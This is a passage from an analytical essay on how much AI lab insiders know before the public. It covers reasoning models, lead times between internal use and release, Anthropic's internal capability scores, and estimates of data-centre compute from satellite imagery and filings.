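Pachocki was thinking that night on the scale of a lifetime, which is too vague to count as a forecast of o1 or o3. By the time of o1's release, the team knew that accuracy rose with both training compute and thinking time. Brown considered this finding more important than the model itself, and expected the gains to go further than many people realised. The team was much less sure which tasks would benefit. Lightman thought it reasonable to expect further gains where o1 was already strong, but found it harder to say whether it would improve at things it did badly. It was already better than he was at competition mathematics but worse at software engineering, and he could not fully explain the difference.

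OpenAI was also unsure how people would receive o1. Brown recalls a big internal debate about whether people would be impressed by its mathematics or disappointed that it was not better at everything. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* said the most important message of the launch was that OpenAI did not fully know how to use its own model.

Staff did know about some improvements in advance. McGrew says that while OpenAI was training o1, it already wanted the model to use tools while reasoning, such as a web browser or a program it could run. This was difficult to build and first reached users with o3, about six months after o1-preview. An employee could have predicted the feature with some confidence because the company already planned to build it.

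Labs can also look ahead by spending far more on a model's answers than any customer would. Brown calls this a window into the future in his slides for Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), since an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. On the AIME mathematics exam, for example, o1 needed 1,000 attempts per problem to reach 93%. The o3 model, which OpenAI released seven months after o1-preview, scored about 92% with one attempt per problem. But OpenAI had published the o1 result, so outsiders could also have guessed that later models would score this well with fewer attempts. The method also requires a way to recognise the best answer, which is easier in mathematics than in most office work.

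McGrew and Pachocki, who both helped run OpenAI's research while it developed o1, disagreed about how quickly reasoning would improve after o3. Speaking in 2025, McGrew thought that labs were using up the easy improvements and that progress would get slower and slower. In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), an interview from that July, Pachocki expected progress to speed up. By late 2026, growth in OpenAI's capability scores had not clearly slowed.

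Inside knowledge could also have prevented an overestimate. Buck thinks OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up RL on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. Some outsiders still took the possibility of such gains seriously in 2025.

### What outsiders and rival labs knew

The idea behind reasoning models was public. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors*, an attempt to explain Q* from published work, points to a January 2022 paper in which Google researchers showed that models do better when prompted to reason one step at a time. In STaR, a method published that March, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and researchers then train it on the attempts that reached the right answer. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* also traces the main ideas to research from before o1. *Here's something that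 confuses me about o1/o3*, a forum comment, recalls people discussing RL on chains of thought "countless times in 2022-2023" and asks why the labs took so long.

Another clue came in July 2023, when Brown joined OpenAI and announced that he would try to make the methods he had used in poker and Diplomacy truly general. By the end of that year, an attentive outsider could have worked out that OpenAI was training models to reason and that some of its staff were excited about a result, but could not have known how strong the result was or that it kept improving with compute.

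Many also guessed the mechanism wrong. OpenAI's model wrote one long chain of thought and learned to correct itself along the way. People had expected a program that would search through many possible lines of reasoning, as DeepMind's AlphaGo searched through moves, because the name Q* suggested a combination of Q-learning, an RL algorithm, and A*, a search algorithm.

Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about RL with chains of thought. The mistake is understandable because, according to McGrew, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was at OpenAI when its first experiments with test-time compute began in 2020. But he left before the results that convinced Pachocki and Brown.

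A story from Brown's former colleague provides some support for Buck's report. When OpenAI announced o1, the colleague's new co-workers at another lab were alarmed, and the lab redirected its whole research agenda towards reasoning. This suggests that a research group at a serious competitor had either not tried the method at scale or not seen it work. But Brown is passing on somebody else's account and does not name the lab, so the story cannot show what every competitor knew.

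Other labs followed within months once the public knew that reasoning models worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a surprisingly simple procedure. DeepSeek trained its base model, V3, by rewarding it for reaching the right final answer in the required format, and gave this first version, R1-Zero, no examples of human reasoning to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also wrote longer answers, and at one point suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work.

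DeepSeek says it left out human examples because it suspected they would hold the model back. That was a prediction about the method, but the company published it after o1 had shown that reasoning models worked, so it is weak evidence of foresight. DeepSeek's RL algorithm came from a 2024 paper and was not copied from OpenAI. o1 probably gave DeepSeek and the others confidence that the approach deserved a large share of their chips. Before September 2024, only people inside OpenAI had good grounds for that confidence.

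### Chinchilla, ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V3

The Chinchilla result is the other clear case of a lab knowing something important before the public. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published it in March 2022, and Buck thinks knowing it that early would have helped to predict AI progress.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of switching from Gopher's split between model size and training text to Chinchilla's. In the original version, the switch lowers the loss as much as nearly four times the compute would. In the corrected version, it is equivalent to a little over twice the compute. Somebody who knew this in 2021 could have predicted that the next large models would be better than the trend in compute suggested, and that they would not need more parameters. Outsiders who measured progress by parameter count saw few models much larger than GPT-3 and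 could easily have concluded that scaling had stalled.

Three companies apparently reached the Chinchilla result separately, as one would expect, since any lab could find it by training enough small models with the right settings. Reasoning models took longer to spread, perhaps because a lab first had to decide that the work was worth continuing after years of failed attempts.

At other times, insiders were as surprised as everyone else. OpenAI's staff had complete access to the model behind ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, and the public had been able to use similar models for months. Neither group foresaw how millions of people would react to a free chat interface, which no training experiment could have measured. OpenAI later devoted part of a podcast episode to why ChatGPT's success had surprised the company.

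DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and, according to Buck, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Those companies' own scaling experiments did not measure how efficiently a Chinese competitor could train models. V3 then became the base model for R1, so anyone who had underestimated V3 was likely to underestimate how soon DeepSeek could build a reasoning model.

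### Whether a scaling experiment can reveal a new method

Scaling experiments run an existing training method at different scales. OpenAI could not have discovered reinforcement learning on chains of thought by extending its pretraining curve, because that curve described only pretraining and not the effect of adding a new training stage.

Chinchilla is the closest to a counterexample, because it came entirely from scaling experiments and changed how labs train models. But Hoffmann and colleagues found better values for model size and the amount of training text, which every lab was already choosing.

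Small experiments might even have made reasoning look unpromising. Brown believes that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps, and that the method would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2. If he is right, a lab that tried the idea only on its smallest models would have dropped it. But Brown is judging in hindsight, and Shen and colleagues later got gains from RL with very small chess-playing models, though only after teaching them to write out possible continuations.

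Bugs can also make a good method look ineffective. Pachocki says that OpenAI had to fix many bugs before its reasoning models began to develop their own ways of thinking. Neural networks tend to learn something even when part of the set-up is wrong, so the only sign of a bug may be a disappointing score, which a bad idea would also produce.

Researchers sometimes learn more from an experiment than they set out to. Brown and his colleagues had long discussed how to get a model to notice its mistakes and backtrack. Then they tried letting it think for longer, as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared without anyone designing it. Years earlier, Pachocki and Sidor had scaled up an existing RL algorithm on the video game Dota 2 to find out where it would fail, intending to then look for a new approach, but it kept working.

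DeepSeek's run also had a sharp rise in both score and answer length at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to the earlier steps would have missed this rise unless they knew about the planned change and had some idea of its effect.

Scaling experiments measure methods that somebody has already thought of, though they can show that a method works better than its inventors expected. None of the accounts of o1 describes a scaling curve that pointed to reasoning before anyone had tried it. In 2023, a list of a lab's unusual experiments would have been more useful to a forecaster than a more precise loss curve.

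Whether to expect another method of this importance is a matter of judgement. Pachocki thinks new algorithms are largely discovered in the course of scaling, and says that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. On that view, a lab with fast-growing clusters can expect more such discoveries, though it can't say what they will be. McGrew expects that no fundamental concept beyond transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning will have emerged by 2035.

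## How long insiders have a model before the public does

OpenAI's staff saw convincing results from reasoning training more than a year before anyone outside could use o1. For most of that time, they had a promising method and some experimental models, but o1 did not yet exist. The wait between a model being finished and the public getting it is usually shorter, and its length depends on which events count as finishing and release.

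| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | First convincing results, mid-2023 | Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | About 14 months |
| o1 | Press reports of Q*, November 2023 | Release of o1-preview, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | About 4 months |
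| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 24, 2026 | Launch of the related Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Start of METR's access | METR's published summary, September 1, 2026 | At least 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's first warning about it, August 18, 2026 | General availability, by September 5, 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's notes on it, September 23, 2026 | Release, November 9, 2026 | Almost 7 weeks |

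The seven months for GPT-4 include all the training and testing after pretraining. The four months for o3 are counted from its public announcement, so they measure how long outsiders knew about the model before they could use it.

Several of the 2026 intervals are minimums. OpenAI's employees had tested Astra's hacking ability by August 18, so they must have had the model before then. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's programming agent Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said that productivity had jumped so much that the company moved some plans forward by about six months. Two or three weeks of use could hardly have done that, but he did not say when staff first got the model.

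METR's work on two Anthropic models before their release also gives minimum lead times, since Anthropic's staff presumably had both models earlier. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before it published a summary (METR, 2026). Its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 47 days before that model came out, according to a later summary (METR, 2026).

The length of the wait can depend just as much on which release is treated as its end. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, a month or two after staff began using it. On June 9 it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for everyone. But *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), written about four months after the first internal use, still counts Mythos as unreleased. The wait is therefore under ten weeks if it ends with the April release, 15 weeks if it ends with Fable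 5, and more than four months if it ends only with the public release of Mythos itself.

Models also change between first use and release, and the checkpoint a lab sells may be better than the one its staff first tried. This complicates the compulsory waiting period that annawang (2026) designs in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, because the wait could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the final one. She prefers that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. Records of these submissions would also give researchers much better data on lead times than they can piece together from announcements and interviews.

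### Anthropic's internal models in 2026

The best evidence so far comes from one company, Anthropic. In its November 2026 assessment of the company, METR published a chart of AECI scores (Anthropic's internal capability index) for both public models and internal snapshots, although Anthropic redacted much else. The snapshots include an early version of Mythos Preview and others with neutral names such as Model 2 and Model 4. METR dates each snapshot from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the chart leaves out any earlier period when only a few people had access.

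In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to make a daily comparison of the capabilities available inside Anthropic and those available to the public. The comparison ran from late February, when the early Mythos snapshot arrived, to late September, when Model 4 arrived. The public was behind by an average of about 5 AECI points, or 5.4 after accounting for a period when Anthropic had rolled Fable back.

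An average like this leaves out a lot because the gap changes in steps. It widens when staff get a better model and narrows when the company releases one. If insiders are 8 points ahead for two months and 2 points ahead for the next two, the average is 5, though they were never 5 points ahead. Brinton's period also starts on a day when a large gap opened, which may have raised his average slightly.

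The choice of checkpoint makes a smaller difference. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that Model 2 and Model 3 Early have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models, but their scores differ from the public models' scores by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay took each pair to be two checkpoints of one pretrained model. That difference equals about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent rate.

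On December 4, Kaplan published charts that bring the record up to date. They include three internal models:

| Model | Date | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model | August 2026 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 (public) | November 9, 2026 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on the charts, says Anthropic had not released any of the three models. The November model also had a much lower pretraining loss, so RL probably doesn't explain all of its lead.

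The delay can be estimated from these scores without assuming a long-run rate of progress. Fable 5.2 scores between the August and September internal models. If those were Anthropic's best models at the time, the company passed Fable 5.2's level between those two dates. Placing each model in the middle of its month and drawing a straight line between their scores puts the crossing in early September, about ten weeks before the November model. This estimate could be off by several weeks either way, depending on the exact dates and the noise in the scores.

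A public model can also overtake an internal model that is never released. Fable 5.2, which the public had by November 9 at the latest, scores higher than the August model. The September model was still ahead of everything Anthropic had released when Kaplan's charts came out, at least nine weeks after staff got the model.

### From index points to weeks

Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compared the November model's 186.3 with Fable 5.2's 179.4 on the day Kaplan published them. The gap is 6.9 points. To turn it into time, divide it by the number of points Anthropic's models gain in a year:

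weeks = 52 × gap / points per year

dprkay gives the slope of METR's recent trend line as 29 points a year, which makes the gap 52 × 6.9 / 29, or about 12 weeks.

The slope is uncertain. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the recent rate is 29, the earlier one was about 15. The table treats that earlier rate as exact and shows how the answer changes:

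| Slope | Points per year | Weeks for 6.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before October 2025 | 15 | 24 |
| 1.5 times the earlier rate | 23 | 16 |
| METR's recent trend (1.9 times) | 29 | 12 |
| Opus models only, from dprkay's chart | 34.8 | 10 |
| 2.8 times the earlier rate | 43 | 8 |

A fair range is therefore 8 to 16 weeks, which includes the 10 weeks from Kaplan's dated models. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks widen the range. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs. At 1.4 times the same earlier rate, the gap would be about 17 weeks. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less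 tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The calculation also assumes steady progress. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced the Mythos models, which are larger than the Opus models, and then rose at about 1.6 times the old rate. METR argued that a jump alone doesn't explain the scores, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a steeper slope fitted the data quite well. Suppose a larger model adds 5 points at once. At 29 points a year, the formula converts those 5 points into nine weeks of progress, even if the lab could have gained them sooner by training the larger model sooner.

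Anthropic's models don't all follow one line either. In dprkay's charts, the Opus models gain 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models 27 to 29. Those rates can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. The Opus models may have been catching up because Anthropic could now train them on answers from Mythos, a technique called distillation. dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation.

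A simpler mistake is to compare scores from different sources. A reply to Lifland points out that Anthropic's documentation gives Mythos 5.2 an AECI of 177.12, while Kaplan's chart gives 179.4 for Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Anthropic may have changed how it weights the benchmarks. Subtracting 177.12 from 186.3 would give a gap of 9.2 points and a lead of more than 16 weeks. Epoch AI's public index uses other benchmarks and puts Fable 5.2 at 173, so subtracting that from an AECI score would be even more misleading.

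### Whether the wait is getting longer

Competition probably shortened the time labs kept a model before releasing it between GPT-4 and early 2026. In 2022 OpenAI could keep GPT-4 for seven months after pretraining with little risk that a competitor would sell something better first. By 2026 a lab that waited that long would have lost customers to two or three others. The lead times are consistent with this but can't prove it, because GPT-4's seven months are counted from the end of pretraining, and nobody outside Anthropic knows when the pretraining of Mythos 5.2 ended.

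Safety is now one of several reasons to expect longer waits. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

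Governments have also added delays. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites US export controls on Fable, restrictions on the public release of GPT-5.6, and laws that apply mainly when a company offers a model to the public. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a transparency report with risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model publicly. Such rules give a lab more work to do before it can sell a model, while its researchers keep using it.

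Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that labs also have their own incentives to withhold models. To release a model, a lab has to build filters against misuse, prepare interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and involve its lawyers and press office. It also has to train the model for things customers want, such as designing slides, that don't help with AI research. This work is a distraction if the lab cares most about building the next model quickly. Patel expects the leading lab to eventually stop releasing anything close to its best model.

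Internal use is already heavy enough to make this plausible. By mid-August 2026, according to Liberty, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of a human researcher. But labs still need revenue to pay for their chips, and Anthropic went from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 in about ten weeks. Patel is predicting what labs will do if AI research becomes much more automated, not claiming that they have begun to do it.

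The AECI figures do not show whether the gap has already grown. The early December gap of 6.9 points is larger than Brinton's average of 5, but it was measured just after a new internal model arrived, when the gap is usually near its widest. A fair comparison would use the average gap over the whole cycle up to the November model's release, and Anthropic has not published that average.

Patel also makes a good case for measuring the gap in capability instead of months. If progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger gap. A 90-day delay amounted to about 4 AECI points at Anthropic's rate of progress before October 2025 and amounts to about 7 at the recent rate. A lab could truthfully say that it was releasing models as promptly as ever while the public fell further behind. Conversely, a year's delay would matter little if models had stopped improving.

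Points are also an imperfect measure, because equal steps on an index may not be equal steps in ability. It is safer to report both figures and a few concrete differences in ability, such as whether the internal model can break into systems that the public one cannot.

Insiders' early access matters for policy because an internal model can help to build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that when a lab withholds a model from the public but uses it for AI research, outsiders lose a chance to notice what is coming, while the most dangerous use continues. The essay concedes that a release also helps competitors speed up their own research, and that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Patel proposes that no lab should use a model to build another until the public has had it for at least 90 days. This rule would end insiders' lead in using models for AI research,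 though they would still see each model first while testing it.

### What early sight of a model is good for

People with early access can observe a model that outsiders have to guess about. On September 23, METR thought that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task in which an agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model under tight limits. METR also thought, with less confidence, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anyone who knew this in September was ahead of the public until November 9, when customers could start testing the model themselves.

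Even good access to a model leaves questions open. METR called its assessment of Mythos 5.1 preliminary, although it had scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and its own small set of tests. Staff who use a model for their daily work may learn more, but this takes time, so part of their lead over the public will have passed before they know what the model is good for.

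Seeing a model early helps most when it departs from the trend. In late February 2026, Anthropic's employees could see that Mythos Preview was far better than the company's earlier releases would have suggested. Outsiders extending the public trend that month could not have known this. Early access reveals less when a model is roughly on trend. In a comment on Lifland's note about the November model, one reader calculated that an Opus model keeping up the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reached 185 by mid-November. The internal model scored 186.3, a difference of a little over two weeks of progress at that pace. The reader made this calculation after seeing the internal model's score, so it is not a forecast, but it used only the pace of public models.

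A sensible outsider also knows that labs have better models than the ones they sell. An outsider who used Brinton's average and added 5 points to Fable 5.2's score would have estimated 184.4 for Anthropic's best internal model. That is about 1.9 points too low, or between three and four weeks of progress. This 1.9-point error is a better measure of what the insider's knowledge added than the full 6.9-point gap, though an index score leaves out most of what the insider would have noticed about particular abilities.

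For now, insiders lose this advantage every few months, when a release lets outsiders correct their estimates, and they regain it only by seeing the next model. If labs begin to keep their best models private permanently, the advantage will last longer.

Early access does little to help forecast models that do not yet exist. An insider who has used the November model and wants to predict what Anthropic will have a year later must still choose a rate of progress. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and the year-ahead forecasts from its two ends differ by about 20 AECI points, roughly ten times the 1.9-point advantage from early access. To narrow that range, the insider would need to know what will determine the next models' capabilities, including how much computing power the lab will have for training.

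## What knowing future cluster sizes adds

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and its owner can't hide it. Employees know which clusters their lab has ordered and roughly when the chips will be running. Much of this also reaches the public through company announcements, building permits, satellite images, chip sales and financial filings.

### How outsiders measure a data centre

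Epoch AI opened a public database of large AI data centres in November 2025, starting with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). Together, these sites held the equivalent of about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 15% of all the AI computing capacity that customers had received by then. By December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

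The method depends mainly on heat. AI chips need so much cooling that the equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's staff count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out how much power the computers inside can draw. They then convert power into chips:

chips = computing power in watts / (watts per chip × 1.74)

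The factor of 1.74 accounts for the rest of the server and the network. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from records of who bought which chips, assuming a chip goes into use about three months after sale.

Air-quality permit applications also help in estimating cluster size, because they list the number and size of a data centre's backup diesel generators. Builders sometimes publish figures themselves. Crusoe, which works on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report.

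Epoch AI has six estimates for Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and considers 147 the most reliable. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit document implies 211.7 megawatts. This match is closer than one should normally expect, because Epoch AI has found only two such figures to check against and has adjusted its model to fit its reference data. It estimates that its computing power figures have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

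Epoch AI once made a larger mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans. Trackers also disagree. Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it (FAS, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*), so the public can't easily find out why the two differ.

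Epoch AI judged from an image of Abilene taken on September 26, 2025 that the first two buildings were probably in full operation. If each building draws 147 megawatts, of which the computers use 105, and each chip draws 1,200 watts, the formula gives about 50,000 chips per building, or 100,000 in total. Almost a year later, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas (吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a Chinese news report). Assuming he meant Abilene, an outsider could have estimated the cluster's size long before the announcement, but could not have learned from the image which model OpenAI would train there, or when.

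Knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to tell who is using them either. Labs rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms. SpaceX, which builds its own data centres, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

Financial filings provide some of this information. On October 26, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing disclosed $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of the year and about $800 billion in chip contracts. Before the filing, only insiders and business partners would have known the full size of those commitments.

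### From chips to loss

To turn a cluster into a forecast, start with the number of operations it can perform in one training run:

compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves; some of the time they are waiting for data or for each other. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

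100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

Outsiders can estimate the first number from satellite images but must guess most of the rest. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. The chips' speed depends on how precisely the lab stores its numbers. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers.

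The uncertainties in chip count, utilisation and run length multiply. Suppose an outsider knows only that a lab will use between 70,000 and 140,000 chips, at 30% to 50% utilisation, for 60 to 120 days. The run could then use between 1.1 × 10^26 and 7.3 × 10^26 operations, an almost sevenfold range. An insider who knows the plan for the run could narrow that range to a few tens of per cent.

The loss is much less sensitive than the compute. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, so it falls by about 3%. The steeper exponent from the Chinchilla formula gives a larger effect:

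| Difference in compute | Fall in reducible loss, exponent 0.05 | Fall in reducible loss, exponent 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (Epoch AI's usual margin) | 1.7% | 5% |
| 2 times | 3.4% | 10% |
| 6.7 times (the range above) | 9% | 25% |

Suppose that 0.50 of the 0.76 loss of OpenAI's model is irreducible, which leaves 0.26 that can be reduced. Doubling compute would then lower the loss by 0.009 with the first exponent and by 0.027 with the second. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at a loss at least 0.06 lower. Misjudging the cluster's size by a factor of two would therefore change the forecast little with the first exponent, but with the second it would shift the predicted loss by nearly half of that 0.06. Outsiders usually don't know the exponent, which a lab learns from its own small training runs, and this is a more serious gap in their knowledge than the cluster's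 size.

Errors in compute forecasts can also be expressed as time. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI (2026), so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is about five months early or late. The effect on capabilities should be smaller, because better algorithms contribute perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, according to a rough estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*. If more compute and data supply the rest, a five-month error in compute amounts to one or two months of overall progress. This probably understates the effect slightly, since researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

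### How a lab divides its chips

Labs closely guard how they divide their chips among experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, the final pretraining run and customers. In the few available figures, final runs take a small part. Epoch AI put their share of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 at about a tenth. To see whether this was typical, it looked at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D spending in January 2026 before selling shares. Both publish most of their models, which makes it possible to estimate what the final runs cost. At these companies too, experiments and other research cost more than the final runs.

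Anthropic's filing divides the total differently, with most of its compute in the first half of 2026 going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given more detail in September. During the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and research done by AI itself took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may be unrepresentative, particularly if a large run started or finished in it.

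A lab could drastically change how it divides its compute without altering anything a satellite can see. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want labs to disclose how they use their compute and independent auditors to verify the figures. In their example, a lab cuts the share it uses to make models more capable from 64% to 19% and raises the share it uses to serve customers from 19% to 51%. The compute for capabilities research falls by a factor of 3.4, a bigger change than most errors in measuring a data centre.

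Schedules are private for the same reason. 机器之心 reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Without the announcement, someone watching Anthropic's data centres could not have told that the run had not begun.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

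In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, wrote on X that outsiders tended to overestimate how much compute the company's models needed. He said the final runs for most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations each, and in many cases considerably less. The disclosure surprised many people who track compute. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

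In the article that accompanied Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan explained that algorithms have improved so quickly in recent years that they account for most of the growth in capability, and pretraining loss is now a much better guide to a model's strength than total training compute. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

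Anthropic's spending fits this account. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. Even if the run cost five times as much, it would be only 7% of that quarter's spending.

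Anthropic had a reason to publicise the figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for their safety rules, and since June the company has argued for lowering it to 10^25. Outsiders can't audit the number, but a company about to sell shares seems unlikely to have invented it.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of labs' training compute, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 operations. He had estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, but now thinks some of them were below 10^26. His estimate was too high partly because he assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers. Measured in chips, it fell by less, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

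An error like this matters more for predicting the next model than for judging the current one, whose abilities anyone can test. If Opus needed only a third of the compute people had assumed, then Anthropic's training recipe was better than they thought, and the company has more room to improve its models by scaling up. Nesov's estimate for the delayed model also fell, from 6 × 10^27 operations with 8-bit numbers to about 1.5 × 10^27 with 16-bit numbers, but even that is at least 15 times what most of this year's Claude models used.

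Public forecasts of large runs have the same weakness. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, based partly on investment and on how developers distribute their compute. Anthropic's statement shows that a lab can have the money and chips for many such runs and prefer to use them for something else, but it covers only one developer, so it doesn't refute the projection.

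Clark's briefing presented GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's largest training run so far. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but gives no chip count. If the run kept 100,000 chips busy for 90 days, and each matched or exceeded an H100's speed, it would have used at least 3 × 10^26 operations.

The announcement includes scores for Anthropic's Opus 5, which Nesov thinks may have used less than 10^26:

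| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 73.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 63.1 |

Astra was far ahead on puzzles and mathematics, about level on software engineering, and slightly behind on the general index. The two models differ in much besides compute, and OpenAI ran ARC-AGI-3 with its own settings, so the table can't isolate the effect of the extra compute. It does show that somebody who knew only the sizes of the two runs could have predicted little about how the models would compare.

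### Limits on growth over the next few years

Compute plans are most useful for judging how fast AI can progress over several years. A lab that wants ten times its present capacity needs land, power and chips, and can't get them all in a few months. Among the sites in Epoch AI's first database, the time from starting construction to reaching a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 must therefore already be under construction or on order.

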